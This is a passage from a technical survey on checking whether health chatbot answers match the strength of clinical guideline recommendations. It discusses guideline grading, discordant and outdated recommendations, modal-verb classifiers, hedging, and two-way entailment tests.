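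Clinicians and postgraduate medical students then checked 1,160 recommendations extracted from 106 of the documents. They scored each field 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct or 1 for correct. Tan and colleagues report that strength had the largest error, with 94.48% of records scoring 1. They give only three figures for the four fields of recommendation text, context, action and goal: 97.07%, 96.29% and 96.81%.

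The percentage for strength counts only records that were fully correct, while the other percentages also count partly correct ones, so strength would look worse even if GPT-4o had extracted every field equally well. The scoring rules also lowered the result for strength, because reviewers who scored an extracted sentence 0 for not being one of the guideline's core recommendations automatically scored its strength 0 too. In one such case, the sentence said that all patients "need to have rehabilitation" after a nerve transfer, but NICE had printed it under its committee's comments, not its recommendations.

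A rough correction is possible if 97.07% is the figure for the recommendation text, the first field in the list. Of the 1,160 records, 64 fell short of full marks for strength, and about 34 of those would have scored 0 automatically. GPT-4o would then have got the strength wrong or partly wrong in about 30 of the remaining 1,126 records, or 2.7%.

This is encouraging, but the check has two limitations. A correct "(none)" presumably counts as a success, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4o reads a grade correctly when there is one. The reviewers also checked only what the model had extracted and did not count the recommendations it missed. If a recommendation is missing, a verifier could have nothing to compare a faithful answer with, or could compare it with the wrong recommendation.

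Tan and colleagues used the records to test whether eight language models followed the guidelines in simulated conversations. The models gave the recommended advice in 21.8% to 63.2% of cases. This score does not measure how strongly the advice was worded, because GPT-4o, now acting as judge, checked only whether the reply contained the recommendation. In one case, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, an immunotherapy, for an eye cancer. The reply said only that newer therapies such as immunotherapy "may also be options", and the judge accepted it.

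### When the wording does not match the label

Guideline authors use many more verbs than any key covers. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* counted 42 main verbs in 448 recommendations from 32 guidelines. The most common were "should", "recommend", "consider", "may", "is", "indicated" and "suggest". A program that relies on verbs could not grade a recommendation whose main verb is a plain "is", because "is" carries no modal force. The count covers only recommendations that rested on expert opinion or on an evidence level that includes it, and it does not relate the verbs to grades, so it can't show how often a verb would suggest the wrong grade.

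The same study found that half of the 32 guidelines graded certainty with a system that puts expert opinion in the same evidence level as weak studies. The European Society of Cardiology's Level C, for example, can mean small studies, expert consensus, or both. If an answer includes the claim "small studies support this" and the record contains only "Level C", the verifier can't tell whether any such studies exist.

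Some advice has no grade because the panel chose not to give one. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined several guidelines, including an Irish sepsis guideline with 71 recommendations graded with GRADE and 18 "best practice statements". Panels usually write such statements, also called good practice statements, when the benefit seems too obvious to need a formal review. The paper describes the 18 as ungraded *strong* recommendations, so a verifier that treats a missing grade as a weak one would wrongly reject an answer that says "should". The record needs a separate value for these statements.

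Other guidelines use one verb for several grades. In *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma*, Jeevanantham, Rajendran and colleagues (2018) planned to use "should" for both strong (grade A) and moderate (grade B) recommendations. They reserved "must" for grade A advice that might cause harm if ignored, and used "may" or "could" for grade C. Under this rule, a "should" recommendation that has lost its grade letter could be grade A or B. The record should then hold both grades, and the verifier should object only to an answer that fits neither. "Should" is an even weaker guide to the grade in the urological guidelines described earlier, where it was the most common modal verb although most recommendations did not have a strong grade.

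A recommendation with a weaker verb can carry a stronger grade. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) reproduces two recommendations from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) on anaemia in cancer patients. Under one, which the panel graded moderate, clinicians "should observe" how the blood responds to cancer treatment before considering a drug that stimulates red blood cells. Under the other, which the panel graded strong, such drugs "can be offered" to certain patients, depending on clinical circumstances. A program that ranked the two recommendations by their verbs would put them in the wrong order.

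The second ASCO example is hard to interpret even with the label recorded. A "strong" label on "can be offered" may mean the panel is confident that the drug is a legitimate option, not that nearly everyone should take it. The answer "you should have this drug" matches the label but is stronger than the recommendation's wording. When the label and the wording conflict like this, the record should include both, and a person should review the case.

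### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

If the strength label is missing, the certainty of the evidence doesn't reliably indicate how strong the recommendation is. GRADE discourages strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, but panels make them often enough that researchers have a term for them, *discordant* recommendations.

Chong and colleagues found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) in eight Irish national guidelines rested on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies. Half of those guidelines concerned emergencies, where trials are scarce. Chong and colleagues also cite analyses that found rates from 12% of strong recommendations in UpToDate, an online medical textbook, to more than half in World Health Organization guidelines.

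Yao and colleagues counted the combinations of strength and evidence in 12 ACC/AHA guidelines. Adding their figures together gives this table:

| Strength | High-quality evidence | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 81 | 402 | 232 |
| Moderate | 15 | 311 | 168 |
| Weak | 2 | 119 | 104 |

A program that guessed "strong" whenever the evidence was high or moderate quality, and "not strong" whenever it was low, would be right for 755 of these 1,434 recommendations, or 53%. Always guessing "not strong" would be right 50% of the time. In the 69 ASCO guidelines that Yao and colleagues also studied, the two methods would be right 63% and 51% of the time, respectively. Aspirin's combination of weak strength and high-quality evidence appears only twice in the table, so almost any method that learned to predict strength from evidence quality would get it wrong.

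Some discordant recommendations are reasonable. Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which GRADE accepts them:

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may help in a life-threatening situation | Vitamin K or plasma for a patient on warfarin with bleeding in the skull | For |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is well established | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer | Against |
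| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful | Antibiotics instead of stomach surgery or radiation for an early lymphoma linked to *H. pylori* bacteria | For the safer option |
| Two options work equally well, and one may be more harmful | ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in pregnancy | Against the riskier option |
| The benefit is modest, and the possible harm is catastrophic | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against |

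In all five situations, according to Andrews and colleagues, the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong. Many discordant recommendations fit none of the five. Yao and colleagues could place only 26 of the 232 ACC/AHA cases and 40 of the 122 ASCO cases. In the Irish guidelines, Chong and colleagues could place roughly seven in ten of the recommendations that had at least some evidence, mostly as life-threatening situations. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* reports an even wider gap between sets of guidelines, with 91 of 104 discordant recommendations judged appropriate in GRADE guidelines but only 19 of 504 in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

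Arguably, a verifier shouldn't enforce a strong recommendation that the panel had no good reason to make. Hormone replacement therapy is an example. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it protected women's hearts after the menopause, and panels issued advice that doctors took as strong. Randomised trials later contradicted the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause. Andrews and colleagues think a weak recommendation, perhaps even one against the therapy, would have suited the evidence of the time.

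A chatbot that said "you may want to consider it" would have given better advice than those panels, but it would have misreported them, and a user who asks what a guideline recommends should be able to find out. The verifier should therefore call such an answer an understatement of the source and separately flag the recommendation as strong advice on weak evidence. If the verifier silently lowered the grade for such recommendations, it would also weaken the advice to give vitamin K to a patient with bleeding in the skull.

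### Choosing the guideline

A record with no errors still leads to a wrong verdict if it comes from the wrong guideline. The table uses aspirin again as the example. It compares the invented sentence "You might consider low-dose aspirin" with the ACC/AHA and USPSTF recommendations for people who have no special risk of bleeding and whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is high enough for both to apply.

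| Patient's age | ACC/AHA, 2019 | USPSTF, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Matches Class 2b | Compatible with grade C, an individual decision |
| 65 | Matches Class 2b | Reverses grade D, advice against starting |
| 75 | Conflicts with Class 3, advice against routine use | Reverses grade D |

Two panels can weigh the same evidence differently without either being wrong, as the two panels on clopidogrel did, so a verifier can't settle the conflict at 65 by working out which panel is right.

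Costs differ between countries. Andrews and colleagues note that a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States and 20 nurses' salaries in China. If the answer names no guideline, the verifier can therefore reasonably use one from the patient's country. If several guidelines still apply, the verifier should check the answer against each and report any disagreement instead of silently choosing one.

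An answer that names its source is easier to check, but the name may be wrong. When Tan and colleagues asked the eight models to identify the guideline behind a recommendation in a conversation, the models gave the correct title in only 3.6% to 29.7% of cases. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best, and newer models may do better. A verifier should still confirm that the named document contains the recommendation.

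### Outdated guidelines

A checker can also choose the right organisation's guideline but use an outdated edition. *GUIDE* (2026) puts the typical update cycle at more than two years, and old editions stay online after new ones appear. In 2016, the USPSTF gave grade B to starting aspirin at ages 50 to 59 for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more and no increased risk of bleeding. Its 2022 statement lowered this to grade C. An AI answer telling such a person that "aspirin is recommended" would therefore match the 2016 statement but be too strong for the current one.

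Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such changes. Their benchmark, DriftMedQA (also called ConflictMedQA), contains 195 recommendations from diabetes and HIV guidelines current in February 2025, each paired with an "outdated" version that contradicts it. In 53 pairs they changed only the intensity, for example from "may consider" to "should recommend". They placed both versions in invented patient scenarios, 4,290 in all, and asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice.

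GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Its average of about 65% was the highest of the seven models, although a model that endorsed everything would score 50%. All the models sometimes endorsed both the current and the outdated version of a recommendation. Even Ministral-8B, the most consistent, did so in 34% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one version.

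Giving the models the text of the current recommendations made them endorse current advice more often, but did not reliably help them reject outdated advice. With this text, the small model Llama-3-8B endorsed both the old and current versions in 70% of pairs, up from 45%. Combining the retrieved text with further training that rewarded the current version lowered this to 26%. So even when a verifier gives a language model the right guideline, the model may miss a changed verb.

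These results are limited evidence about real updates because Wu and colleagues wrote the outdated versions by hand instead of taking them from old guidelines, and the models date from around 2024. Changes in how care is delivered and changes of treatment produced the most contradictions, more than changes in intensity did.

Linking each record to the one that replaced it, and keeping the old grade, is more useful than filtering by date alone, because an old recommendation can remain valid. Tan and colleagues point out that the American advice to vaccinate everyone aged six months or older against influenza every year, unless they have a contraindication, appears in both the 2022–23 and the 2024–25 editions. When an answer is too strong or too weak, the verifier can use the link to check whether it matches the previous edition. If it does, the developers should look for an old document in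 the chatbot's sources before they try to change how it words its advice.

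## Identifying how strongly an AI answer recommends something

A guideline recommendation often comes with a grade, but a verifier has to judge the strength of a chatbot's answer from its wording alone. It first finds the cue, the word or construction that might indicate strength. It then decides what the cue expresses in that sentence, such as permission or a guess, and what it applies to, such as taking a drug or only talking about it. The verifier needs all of this before it can assign a level of strength.

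### Why a list of words fails

A simple program might search for modal verbs and rank them, with "must" at the top, "should" below it and "may" at the bottom. The invented sentences in this table show how this method goes wrong. They are about thiazide diuretics, a common type of blood pressure drug, and the last column shows how strongly each sentence recommends them.

| Sentence | Cue | What the cue does | What it governs | Strength |
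|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You must have a blood test before starting a thiazide." | "must" | States an obligation | The blood test | None |
| "Your blood pressure should fall within a few weeks." | "should" | Makes a prediction | The drug's effect | None |
| "Thiazides may lower your potassium." | "may" | Reports a possibility | A side effect | None |
| "You may take the tablet with or without food." | "may" | Gives permission | How to take the drug | None |
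| "Consider adding a thiazide diuretic." | "consider" | Gives an instruction | Thinking about the drug | Weak |
| "Add a thiazide diuretic." | Imperative verb | Gives an instruction | Adding the drug | Strong |

The program would get the order almost backwards. It would rank the sentence about the blood test highest and find nothing in "Add a thiazide diuretic", the only strong recommendation of the six.

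A bare imperative is strong because it tells the reader to act and mentions no alternative. NICE's strong recommendations take this form. But an imperative can also concern a detail of a treatment someone has already chosen, as in "Take it in the morning". An imperative is weaker under a heading such as "Options to discuss with your doctor", where the bullet point "Add a thiazide diuretic" is one possibility among several. A sentence can also be firm without a modal verb or an imperative, as in "The best next step is a thiazide."

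"Consider" needs separate handling because it recommends thinking about a treatment and leaves open whether to use it. In "You should consider a thiazide," the firm "should" applies to thinking about the drug. A verifier that applied it to taking the drug would wrongly report an overstatement.

### What two annotated collections found

Before general language models could follow written instructions, researchers trained classifiers for this job on sentences that people had labelled by hand. For one such collection, Henning, Macher and colleagues (2022), in *MIST*, labelled 3,737 uses of "can", "could", "may", "might", "must" and "should" in scientific papers. The papers came from computational linguistics, computer science, materials science, agriculture and earth science. Annotators chose from seven functions, and could pick more than one:

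- feasibility: someone is able to do something
- capability: a thing has a certain ability or property
- inference: the writer concludes something from evidence
- speculation: the writer is guessing
- options: something is one of several possibilities
- deontic: a requirement, obligation or wish
- rhetorical: a stock phrase, such as "we should note that"

"May" was the hardest verb. Of about 510 uses, 257 expressed speculation, 205 expressed options, and only 25 were deontic. Materials science writers sometimes used "may" where they could have written "can", as in "stress-strain data may be obtained for ductile materials". Of about 460 uses of "should", 330 were deontic and 127 marked an inference. The deontic label also covers sentences about what a battery should withstand, so it doesn't always indicate advice to a person.

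Henning and colleagues then trained classifiers and measured them with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed labels against false ones and weights rare labels as heavily as common ones. The best score was 85.7 for "should" but only 50.2 for "may", the verb that many panels use for their weakest recommendations. Classifiers trained on other kinds of writing did poorly on scientific papers. On a simplified set of labels, one trained on news text scored 39.8 for "should" in scientific papers, against 84.1 for one trained on *MIST*. Since *MIST* contains neither medical papers nor chatbot answers, a classifier trained on it would need to be tested on health advice before anyone relied on it there.

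Contracts pose a similar problem, because tenants need to know what they must do and what they may do. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) introduces LexDeMod, a collection of 7,092 sentences from 23 leases, labelled for obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation and no entitlement. The separate "no obligation" category is useful in medicine, where "you must not take aspirin" and "you don't have to take aspirin" both contain a negative but give different advice.

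Sancheti and colleagues also used LexDeMod to compare a word list with a trained model. The word-list program looked for known phrases and used grammar to link them to a party. When it assigned a category, it was right about 80% of the time, but it found only 47% of the correct labels. A fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa-large, had similar precision (77%) and found 79% of them. The program missed so many labels because the leases used 383 different phrases to express rights and duties, and 45% of those phrases contained no modal verb. For example, "Tenant agrees to pay the rent" creates the same obligation as "Tenant shall pay the rent". However, the trained model's F1 score fell from 78 on leases to 48 on employment contracts.

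Each LexDeMod label applies to a particular party. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. Removing the information about which party was meant lowered the model's F1 score from 78 to 58. In medicine, "Patients should be offered a statin" likewise puts an obligation on the doctor and leaves the patient free to refuse. An answer that changes this to "you should take a statin" keeps "should" but moves the obligation to the patient, so the verifier should record who is supposed to do what.

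### Asking a language model instead

A developer can now describe the categories in a prompt and have a general language model label each sentence, without collecting thousands of examples. This approach can handle imperatives and unusual phrases that no list contains, and the older collections of examples are still useful for testing. It is hard to say how much more accurate it is than a trained classifier, partly because there is no standard benchmark for telling the senses of modal verbs apart, as Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) note in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*.

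Prompted models can also rely on keywords. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested models on 445 examples that involve a duty and 445 everyday examples that don't. The duty is typically implicit, as when a father of two updates his children's emergency contact details at school. Models judged whether each example involved a duty, first as written and then with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" added. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model judged to involve a duty.

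| Model | Duty, no obligation word | Duty, word added | No duty, no obligation word | No duty, word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 99% | 4% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma-9B | 90% | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 39% | 97% | 2% | 88% |

Adding a word took GPT-4o from almost never identifying an obligation in the everyday examples to almost always identifying one, raising its average rating from 0.10 to 4.90 on a scale from 0 to 5. People's average rating rose less, from 1.90 to 3.33.

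Some of this behaviour is correct for a verifier. Park and colleagues count it as an error when a model finds an obligation in "You should have an umbrella when it rains", because nobody has a moral or legal duty to carry one. But the sentence still *recommends* an umbrella. A verifier has to report how firmly an answer tells someone to take aspirin, whether or not that person ought to take it. Reading "should" as strong advice is therefore often right. The bias does harm when "should" has another meaning, as in "your blood pressure should fall".

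The low figures for duties stated without an obligation word may matter more. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them, which suggests that a model relying on keywords could also miss advice that has no modal verb. This evidence is indirect, because the examples described what someone does rather than telling anyone what to do. An instruction such as "Add a thiazide diuretic" is more explicit, and models may recognise it far more often.

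The wording of the question changed the results. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found almost no obligations in the everyday examples, with or without the added words. In a separate test on everyday sentences containing obligation words, the six models wrongly found an obligation 88% of the time on average. Adding two positive and two negative worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 41%, and also asking the models to explain their reasoning lowered it to 28%. The models still recognised 95% of the real duties. A verifier's prompt could use the same method, with examples that include an imperative, a predictive "should" and a "must" that applies only to a blood test.

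The model also needs the surrounding sentences. Başar and colleagues tested whether language models represent "may" differently when it expresses a belief than when it expresses permission or ability. They averaged a model's internal representations of the word for each sense, then assigned new examples to the closer average. With Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, this method identified 99% of the belief uses but only 27% of the others when the sentences had no context. Belief is also the more common sense, accounting for 83% of uses of "may" in the mostly written American English that the researchers cite. On a different set of examples, in which a preceding sentence made the meaning clear, the method identified 100% of the belief uses and 90% of the others.

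Pythia was the largest model tested, and today's LLM judges may need less help. Still, a judge that receives only "you may take aspirin" has less information than one that also receives the user's question, "Am I allowed to take aspirin with this?"

The judge can assign a level once it has settled the function and the scope. The levels should be coarse, because readers can't reliably distinguish phrases of similar strength. Strong, weak and none will cover most sentences, with "unclear" for phrases such as "aspirin is a good choice", which could mean that the reader should take aspirin or only that it is a sensible option. When the answer is compared with the guideline, "unclear" is treated as a range that covers both strong and weak.

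### How often models use obligation words

Language models use words such as "should" less often than people do, so a program tuned on human advice could misjudge how strongly their answers recommend something. In *The Deontic Gap*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) measured how often "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should" appear per 10,000 words in several collections of text.

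| Type of text | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Questions and answers | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |
| Benchmark covering ten kinds of writing | 14.1 | 23.6 |
| Personal advice and moral judgements | 13.0 to 33.5 | 47.9 and 51.0 |

The last row is the closest to what a health chatbot does. It covers eleven models' responses to requests for personal advice and to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Every model fell well below the human rates. The question-and-answer collection includes medical questions, but Hart and colleagues don't report them separately. Its AI answers come from early versions of ChatGPT.

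The word counts don't show that AI advice is weaker. The researchers counted words without deciding what each one meant, so a "should" that makes a prediction counts as much as one that gives an instruction. They also left out "may", "consider" and bare imperatives. A chatbot that answers with a list of commands ("Drink plenty of water. Stop the ibuprofen. See a doctor today.") therefore has a rate of zero, even though its advice is very firm. The counts also don't show whether models replace "should" with imperatives.

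The AI and the human writers differed in their choice of words as well as in the total. In the question-and-answer texts, the AI used "need to" 8.7 times per 10,000 words and the human writers used it 6.4 times. Guideline keys rarely define "need to", so a verifier built from them would have no level for a phrase that chatbots use often. The instructions to the judge ought to include "need to", because "you need to take this every day" is at least as firm as "you should".

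### Hedges that sit in another sentence

Chatbots often give firm advice in one sentence and qualify it later. Some qualifications change the recommendation. "Take aspirin daily" becomes much weaker if the answer adds that this makes sense only for people with a low risk of bleeding who have talked it over with a doctor. A general disclaimer such as "This information does not replace professional advice" doesn't weaken the recommendation, because it would fit under any medical answer and gives the reader no reason to doubt this one in particular.

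When judging strength, the verifier should ignore any sentence that could follow the opposite advice without any change. For example, "Talk to your doctor" could follow advice to take aspirin or advice to avoid it. "Decide with your doctor whether to take aspirin" leaves the choice open, whereas "Start aspirin today and mention it at your next appointment" does not.

Splitting an answer into atomic claims makes it easier to lose hedges that are far from the claims they qualify. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) explain in *TriQua* that short claims are easy to check one at a time but often leave out context needed for the check. They keep that context by attaching qualifiers to a central fact. For example, they attach the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments to the fact that France has a population of 64.5 million. In medical advice, the central claim could be that aspirin is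 an option, with high cardiovascular risk and low bleeding risk as qualifiers.

*TriQua* would need changes before it could check the strength of a recommendation. It extracts only factual information, so a sentence such as "Take aspirin daily" might never reach the verifier. Its score also gives the central fact and each qualifier equal weight. An answer that got the aspirin claim and one qualifier right but the bleeding risk wrong would score two out of three, even though it might recommend aspirin to people the panel told to avoid it.

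Other splitting rules can separate a condition from its advice. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits claims containing more than one statement. One of its rules targets adverbial clauses, which often begin with words such as "because" or "if". In the paper's example, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes two claims. This loses little, since both halves are true. But "Take aspirin if your bleeding risk is low" could become "Take aspirin" and "Your bleeding risk is low", which turns conditional advice into an order and invents a fact about the patient. The system's repair rules check for repetition, claims that still need splitting, and missing names, dates or numbers, so they would not catch a missing "if" or "may".

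A better safeguard is a test from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). A claim passes if a reader can understand it on its own and it means the same thing alone as it does in the original text. "Take aspirin" is easy to understand, but it fails if the original made the advice conditional. The splitter should then add the condition to the claim.

### One answer, several levels

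Suppose a 55-year-old who fits the ACC and AHA's aspirin recommendation asks a chatbot about preventing a first heart attack. The invented reply has five sentences:

> Low-dose aspirin can help prevent a first heart attack. Take 81 mg once a day. Aspirin also makes serious bleeding more likely. It is therefore an option only if your heart risk is high and your bleeding risk is low, and the choice is up to you and your doctor. This information does not replace medical advice.

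The panel graded the recommendation Class 2b, which is weak. Whether the reply matches that grade depends on how much of it the verifier reads at once.

| Text the verifier reads | Strength | Compared with Class 2b |
|---|---|---|
| "Low-dose aspirin can help prevent a first heart attack." | None: describes an effect | No comparison |
| "Take 81 mg once a day." | Strong | Too strong |
| The first three sentences | Strong, with a warning | Too strong |
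| The fourth sentence | Weak | Matches |
| The final disclaimer | None | No comparison |
| The whole reply | Weak, despite one firm instruction | Matches overall |

A verifier that rejects any reply with one overly strong claim would reject this one, even though the fourth sentence restores the choice. One that only checks for a hedge anywhere would accept it, but might also accept a reply whose only hedge was the disclaimer. Averaging the strong and weak sentences would give a middle level found nowhere in the reply.

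The verifier should base its main verdict on the whole reply, because the fourth sentence explains when the instruction in the second applies. It should still report the second sentence separately, since a user who stops reading there would be left with firm advice to take aspirin every day. If the chatbot left out the fourth sentence, the whole reply would be too strong even with the disclaimer.

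## How entailment models handle obligation, permission and hedging

After the verifier finds the advice in an answer, it has to check whether the guideline supports that advice. An entailment model can do this by testing whether the advice follows from the guideline. This works for detecting an invented trial or a wrong dose, but less well for checking the strength of the advice, because weak advice often follows logically from strong advice.

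### What "must" and "may" entail

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, *OA* means "*A* is obligatory", *PA* means "*A* is permitted" and ¬ means "not". The standard version explains both ideas with possible worlds, which are ways that everything could turn out. In an example from *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), "You may eat a cookie" is true if you eat one in at least one world that meets all the requirements actually in force. "You must eat this cookie" is true if you eat it in every such world.

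Standard deontic logic assumes that at least one acceptable world exists, so all the requirements can be met together. Anything that happens in every acceptable world then happens in at least one, so *OA* entails *PA*. *PA* does not entail *OA*, because you might eat the cookie in one acceptable world and leave it in another.

"Not permitted" means the same as "obligatory not to" (¬*PA* = *O*¬*A*), and "not obligatory" means the same as "permitted not to" (¬*OA* = *P*¬*A*).

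A verifier that accepts any answer the guideline entails will correctly reject an answer that says "must" when the guideline says "may". But it will accept an answer that only permits what the guideline firmly advises. GRADE's example of a strong recommendation was folate before and during pregnancy. "You may take folate" follows from that recommendation, but it could leave a woman thinking that folate is a matter of personal preference.

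The low rates of obligation words that Hart and colleagues found in AI advice are one reason to check for understatement as well.

### Testing in both directions

The remedy is to run the entailment model twice, swapping the two texts the second time.

| Guideline entails answer | Answer entails guideline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Match |
| Yes | No | Understated |
| No | Yes | Overstated |
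| No | No | Different content, or conflict |

Take the 55-year-old with high cardiovascular risk and low bleeding risk, for whom the ACC and AHA say aspirin "might be considered". If this counts as plain permission (*PA*), three possible answers give these results:

| Answer | Formula | Guideline entails answer | Answer entails guideline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You should take aspirin." | *OA* | No | Yes | Overstated |
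| "You may take aspirin." | *PA* | Yes | Yes | Match |
| "You should not take aspirin." | *O*¬*A* | No | No | Conflict |

None of these answers is an understatement, because permission is the weakest support for aspirin that the logic can express. But an answer can understate the guideline's advice against aspirin for people at increased risk of bleeding (*O*¬*A*) by saying "You don't have to take aspirin" (¬*OA*). The guideline entails this answer, but the answer does not entail the guideline, so the verdict is "understated". A test that checked only whether the guideline entails the answer would pass it, even though the answer leaves someone at risk of bleeding free to take the drug.

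When neither text entails the other, the model's remaining labels help show whether the advice contradicts the guideline. "You should not take aspirin" contradicts the 2b recommendation, so a standard model should label it "false". "You should take a statin" is about another drug, so the model should label it "undetermined".

The reverse test should compare a sentence in an answer with a single recommendation, because one sentence will almost never entail a whole page of a guideline. The test also misleads if the two texts cover different patients. Suppose the guideline says that adults at low risk of bleeding may take aspirin, and the answer says that all adults may take it. The answer entails the guideline, but the guideline doesn't entail the answer. The test would call the answer overstated even though both texts say "may", because the answer covers too many people. One solution is to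 rewrite both texts as sentences with the same patient, drug and dose, so that only the strength wording can differ.

Guidelines have more than two levels of strength, but the test can be extended. Let *s*(*G*) and *s*(*A*) be the strengths of the guideline and the answer on one ordered scale, for advice in the same direction. If each phrase means "at least this strong", then

the guideline entails the answer when *s*(*G*) ≥ *s*(*A*), and the answer entails the guideline when *s*(*A*) ≥ *s*(*G*).

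Entailment holds in both directions only when the strengths are equal. To judge this, the model must have learned the order of strengths, and everyday English doesn't show that "is reasonable" and "may be reasonable" are separate classes of recommendation in American cardiology.

### Where guideline wording departs from the logic

Treating "might be considered" as plain permission was a simplification. Permission is neutral, since a hospital may let patients bring their own pillows without recommending it. A Class 2b recommendation still leans towards the action, and a conditional recommendation for an action under GRADE means that most informed people would choose it. "You are allowed to take aspirin" follows from the recommendation but is weaker than it.

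A similar problem occurs at the top of the scale, where standard deontic logic uses one symbol, *O*, for both "should" and "must". An AI answer that changed a guideline's "should" to "must" would count as a match, although Schünemann and colleagues warn against treating even strong recommendations as dictates.

The word "may" also suggests more than it entails. A patient who hears "You may take aspirin" will usually conclude that she doesn't have to. The doctor hasn't said so, but the patient assumes that a doctor who thought she should take it would have told her. Linguists call this inference an implicature. It differs from an entailment in that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "You may take aspirin, and in fact you should."

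If an entailment model treats the implicature as part of the sentence's meaning, "may" means "permitted but not obligatory" (*PA* and ¬*OA*), so "should" contradicts "may" instead of entailing it. The two-way test would still detect that the answer and the guideline differ, but it would label the difference a contradiction and would not show which was stronger. The one-way test would improve, because it would now reject "You may take folate".

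Both readings are defensible. The two-way test depends on the literal reading, but the patient probably acts on the other one. Developers have to choose a reading and state it in the model's instructions.

The word "or" can let wrong advice pass an entailment check. In standard deontic logic, "You must take warfarin" entails "You must take warfarin or aspirin", because anyone who takes warfarin has taken one of the two. But a patient would understand the second sentence as a choice between the drugs. This is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross described in 1941. If the first sentence is the guideline and the second is the AI's answer, a verifier that strictly applied this logic and checked only whether the guideline entails the answer would accept it. The two-way test would flag the answer, but as an understatement rather than as offering the wrong drug.

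Negation adds ambiguity about scope, meaning which part of the sentence "not" applies to. In the ACC/AHA scale, "is not recommended" is advice against a treatment. In ordinary English it can also mean that nobody has recommended it, which would be true of a treatment with a USPSTF grade I. "May not" is at least as troublesome:

- "You may not take aspirin" forbids it.
- "Aspirin may not help you" reports a possibility.
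- "You may decide not to take aspirin" gives permission to go without.

A search for negative words can't separate these. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) searches clinical text for cues such as "no evidence" and "without", and acknowledges that the resulting indicators "do not model scope or syntactic attachment". For the guideline, the verifier can use the direction stored in its record to replace "is not recommended" with "the panel advises against" or "the panel makes no recommendation" before passing the text to the entailment model. The negatives in the AI's answer still need interpreting.

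### Early tests on contracts and on "might"

*Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (Ichida and Meneguzzi, 2020) was an early attempt to use an entailment model on obligations in both directions, checking whether each clause entails the other. Ichida and Meneguzzi trained a small neural network on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which contains 570,000 sentence pairs based on descriptions of scenes. They then gave it pairs of conflicting contract clauses, many of which differed only in the modal verb, and the network scored each possible entailment from 0 to 1.

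| Clause | From "shall" or "will" to "may" | From "may" to "shall" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser "shall" or "may" be responsible for property taxes | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| CoPacker "shall" or "may" deliver the products | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| CBSI "will" or "may" retain the originals | 0.59 | 0.91 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the two-way test would get only the delivery clause right. It would wrongly match the other two pairs, treating an obligation as equivalent to a permission. The tax clause is an awkward example because "may be responsible" sounds more like a possibility than a permission, but a possibility doesn't entail an obligation either.

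The network correctly labelled 82.1% of the test pairs in the Stanford corpus, so a good score on a general benchmark was weak evidence that a model could handle modal verbs. Ichida and Meneguzzi point out that the corpus contains only present-tense descriptions, while contracts are full of modals. The network also gave too little weight to content, assigning a score of 0.92 to the inference from arbitration in Tampa to arbitration in St. Petersburg. A model this small is now obsolete, but anyone using a ready-made entailment model should still check whether its training data contained advice.

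Holliday and colleagues tested 29 large language models on "if" and on the epistemic use of "must" and "might". Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5% on inferences whose validity nobody seriously disputes, compared with 50% for guessing. The models generally identified "might not" and "not must" as equivalent, but did not apply the equivalence consistently. Many accepted an argument worded with "it's not the case that Sue must have been there" but rejected it when worded with "Sue might not have been there".

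Almost all the models also wrongly concluded from "the envelope might be upstairs" and "the envelope might be under a bed" that it might be both upstairs and under a bed. The same mistake with permission could be dangerous in medicine. A model could conclude that a patient who may take ibuprofen, and who may take aspirin, may take the two together. Holliday and colleagues did not test permission, but the risk is a good reason to compare each claim with one recommendation at a time.

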